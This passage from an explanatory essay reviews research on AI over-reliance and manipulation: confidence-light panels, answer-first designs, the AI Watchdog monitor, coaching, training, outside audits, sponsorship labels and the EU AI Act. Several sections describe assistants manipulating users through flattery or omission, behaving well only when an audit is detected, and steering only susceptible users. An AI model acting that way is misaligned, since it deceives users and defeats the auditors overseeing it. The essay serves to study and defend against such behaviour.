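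Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave a confidence rating. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95, 85 and 75 average 85 and turn the light red, while ratings of 95, 95 and 92 average 94 and turn it orange.

Reviewers scored the answers much as in the first trial, without knowing each physician's group. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval includes effects too small to matter much in practice and effects nearly twice the estimate.

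A single score does not separate better resistance to wrong recommendations from better use of correct ones. The trial also tested the reminder and the lights together, so either could have produced most of the effect. A red light might lead one physician to examine the case more closely and another to simply discard the recommendation. The second physician would still be relying on machines, but on three of them. Relying on the models works when they recognise the error, as they may have done with errors that researchers wrote into an otherwise competent answer. But models can share mistakes, and a shared mistake could turn the light green.

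The panel gives some protection against a single dishonest model. If two honest models rate a recommendation at 70 and the manipulator's model rates it at 100, the average is 80 and the light stays red. If the honest ratings were 86, the average would be about 91 and the light would turn orange. But if the assistant's owner runs the panel, the owner can choose the light's colour.

### Answering before seeing the advice

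Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a person's automatic acceptance of advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop and think. In the usual version for AI, the user commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. If a saver has already written down "instant-access account, because I need cash in the spring", a recommendation to lock her money away will conflict with her own answer.

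The best-known test with AI, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), found that forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People also tended to find the most effective designs the most frustrating. Later results have been less consistent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on those judgements. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias. But in Srinivasan and Thomason's science task, a ten-second pause before the final answer reduced errors among highly trusting users.

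Answering before seeing the assistant's recommendation lets users see when they disagree with it, but doesn't tell them who is right. Many of the experiments on over-reliance had people answer first. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, two-thirds of the students who had seen their assistant get everything right still abandoned a correct answer they had felt almost certain about.

People who form their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer can still benefit from good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI served as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources.

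The method also works better than explanations or expressed doubt when the assistant's owner is dishonest, because the saver can write down her choice before she opens the chat. It protects her mainly on matters she understands. If she has never heard of withdrawal penalties, she won't consider them in her first answer.

### Warnings from a separate program

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a program that is separate from the assistant and so does not depend on its honesty. It checks conversations for five manipulative patterns, including flattery, favouring a brand and claiming human experiences. When it detects one, a cartoon dog barks and names the suspected pattern.

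The researchers tested it with 150 people, who used a chatbot running on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation on social media. The chatbot had instructions to use a manipulative pattern at ten points. At one of these, it warmly described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, which it described in one plain sentence.

| Protection | Followed the steered suggestions |
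|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Immediate warning | 53.7% |
| Immediate warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the simple warning led people to follow the steered suggestions statistically significantly less often. The researchers had expected the version with a written reply to work best. Two other groups read a briefing on the five patterns before they began, and one of them also wrote an example. Neither group followed the steered suggestions significantly less often than people without protection.

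The warning changed people's decisions but didn't make them better at reporting manipulation. They could flag any suspicious message, but 80% of people flagged none of the manipulative ones. People flagged flattery only 4% of the time but followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it, the highest rate for any of the five patterns.

A steered suggestion can still be good. At the flattery points, the chatbot complimented the person and then made an ordinary suggestion. Someone who rejects a good museum because a compliment came first gains nothing, so the 18-point reduction may include some good suggestions that people turned down. The hotel was more clearly a bad suggestion, because it was worse on both price and ratings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite evidence that a mistaken monitor can turn people away from accurate content.

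A separate program can still work when the assistant's owner is dishonest, as long as the owner doesn't control that program too. But Watchdog looks for visible signs, such as several warm sentences about one option and a flat one about the other. If the saver's assistant wrote two equally polite paragraphs but left the penalty out of one, Watchdog would probably miss the omission.

### Coaching and telling

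An assistant could instead try to make users better judges, so that they depend on it less. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who judged whether news pictures with headlines were real or fake. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

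The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it. It ran on GPT-4o with web search and argued for the correct answer, and the researchers had already removed the items it misjudged. People who started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations, while those who started out right kept their answer in 99%. Relying on the chatbot was sensible because it was so accurate.

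Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. In MIT's own account of the study, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Conner-Simons describes this as a decline from before the study started, but the baseline was the test that followed the first conversation. Accuracy at the beginning of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over four weeks, which could have been chance.

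The study is weak evidence that using the chatbot damaged people's skills, because it had no group that judged the same news without AI, and tiredness at the end of a 40-minute session may explain part of the fall. It is better evidence that three sessions with a persuasive chatbot taught people little they could use on their own.

According to Conner-Simons, the researchers think an assistant can act "as a coach, versus as a crutch" by asking guiding questions instead of giving answers. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy on fakes during the conversation (−0.18) and higher accuracy afterwards, when people worked alone (0.29). But the questions weren't assigned at random, and they correlated even more strongly with accuracy before the conversation (0.46). The chatbot's task was to persuade people who were wrong and reinforce those who were right, so it may have asked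 more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes and given answers to those who weren't.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite other research in which presenting an assessment as a question improved people's judgement more than a causal explanation did. That supports asking people questions rather than telling them things, but a dishonest coach can choose questions that steer them. "Would you sleep better knowing your rate was fixed?" would lead the saver to the bank's deposit without any false statement.

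### AI literacy training

Training is attractive because users keep what they learn even if the assistant's owner is dishonest. But the physicians in Qazi's first trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when they received flawed recommendations. Neither of his trials included an untrained group, so the training may have helped, but not enough. The second trial suggests that warnings attached to particular cases can give trained users additional help.

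Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers measure literacy. In Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, self-reported familiarity with AI terms was associated with following the assistant more often, but Tully and colleagues found the opposite using objective tests. Someone can feel confident because they know what a language model is, yet be unable to tell when one is wrong about bank fees.

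Training can also help people recognise manipulation without improving their decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe research on "inoculation", in which people see weakened examples of misleading tactics in advance. A review of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that inoculation helped them distinguish reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. But in five studies with 7,286 people, training about emotional manipulation helped them recognise it, and helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. In the Watchdog experiment, people who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more manipulative messages but followed the suggestions about as often as other participants.

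The content of the lesson matters too. Skitka's lesson on automation errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A lesson on flattery and false urgency would likewise do little to protect the saver from an assistant that deceives her by omission. She would benefit more from a habit of asking what a recommended product's main disadvantage is and looking up the answer elsewhere.

### Feedback and audits from outside

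Jones and colleagues found that users adjust their trust to an assistant's record when somebody tells them the right answers. This feedback can come from someone other than the assistant's developer. For example, a consumer organisation could ask each popular assistant 500 questions about bank fees and publish how many it got right. A saver would then know how far to trust her assistant on that subject without having to catch its errors herself.

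The same approach can reveal steering that no single user could recognise. Suppose an auditor invents 1,000 savers with different needs, and independent advisers decide that one bank's deposit is the best choice for 200 of them. If the assistant recommends it to 260, the excess of 60 would need an explanation, because honest errors should favour that bank about as often as its rivals.

A dishonest owner could get around such a test. The assistant might behave well only when it detects an audit, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests. It might also steer only certain users. The models that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful advice only to the susceptible 2%, so an auditor who invented only sensible savers would have missed it. Invented savers also lack two years of stored conversations, so a thorough audit would need access to the assistant's instructions and, with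 users' consent, to samples of real use. If that access depends on the owner's permission, an owner with something to hide could refuse it.

### Disclosure of sponsorship

Disclosure is supposed to let people discount influence that would otherwise be hidden. In experiments by Salvi and colleagues and by Werner and colleagues, however, people often chose the promoted book even when a label disclosed that a chatbot was steering them or they suspected it themselves.

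Labels can fail because they leave the biased information in place. The persuasive chatbots worked largely by making the unsponsored books sound dull, and a label on the sponsored book doesn't make the others sound better. The label "this bank pays for recommendations" gives the saver a reason for doubt, but she would know what to look up if the warning were "this comparison leaves out withdrawal penalties." A label could also put her off a sponsored deposit that is the best one for her.

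Timing may matter as well. In Watchdog, warnings shown with the suspicious message reduced compliance by 18 points, while advance briefings had no reliable effect. Watchdog's tasks differed too much from book shopping to compare its warnings directly with Salvi's labels.

Disclosure is weak against deliberate manipulation because the company that owns the assistant writes the label, and a company that wants to hide a sponsor will not write one. A legal duty to disclose helps only if someone outside the company can find out about the payment.

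### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses over-reliance in Article 14 and manipulation in Article 5. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The design must also enable these people to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The Act uses this term more broadly than psychologists do, to cover over-reliance from any cause.

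Article 14 does not cover most everyday advice. It applies to high-risk systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. A general assistant that suggests a savings account would not normally qualify. The article is also about people assigned to oversee a system, such as a bank employee who reviews its credit decisions, and a saver who asks an assistant for advice has no such overseer.

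Even where Article 14 applies, it calls for users to be aware of the risk of over-reliance, and such awareness has often done little to change their behavior. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even with the word "Verify" on the screen. Article 14 doesn't require a provider to show that users reject more wrong recommendations, although a provider could show this with trials like Qazi's.

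These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Article 5 has applied since February 2025 and covers any AI system, including everyday assistants. It bans a system that uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if four further conditions hold:

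- the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour;
- it does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

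The bank's secret arrangement with the assistant would probably count as deceptive, but whether it was illegal under Article 5 could depend on the harm. A saver who loses 40 euros in interest has hardly suffered significant harm, while one who can't reach her savings when she loses her job might have. Small losses spread over a million users would be a harder case. According to the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves manipulative. It is also debatable whether the word "purposefully" covers an assistant that learned to manipulate people from their thumbs-up ratings, without anyone at the company intending it.

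The ban targets dishonest owners, unlike a label or a confidence score. But a regulator has to show that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made, and it can't do that with one saver's complaint. It would need to compare her choices with those of similar people whom the assistant did not steer, using records that the company holds.
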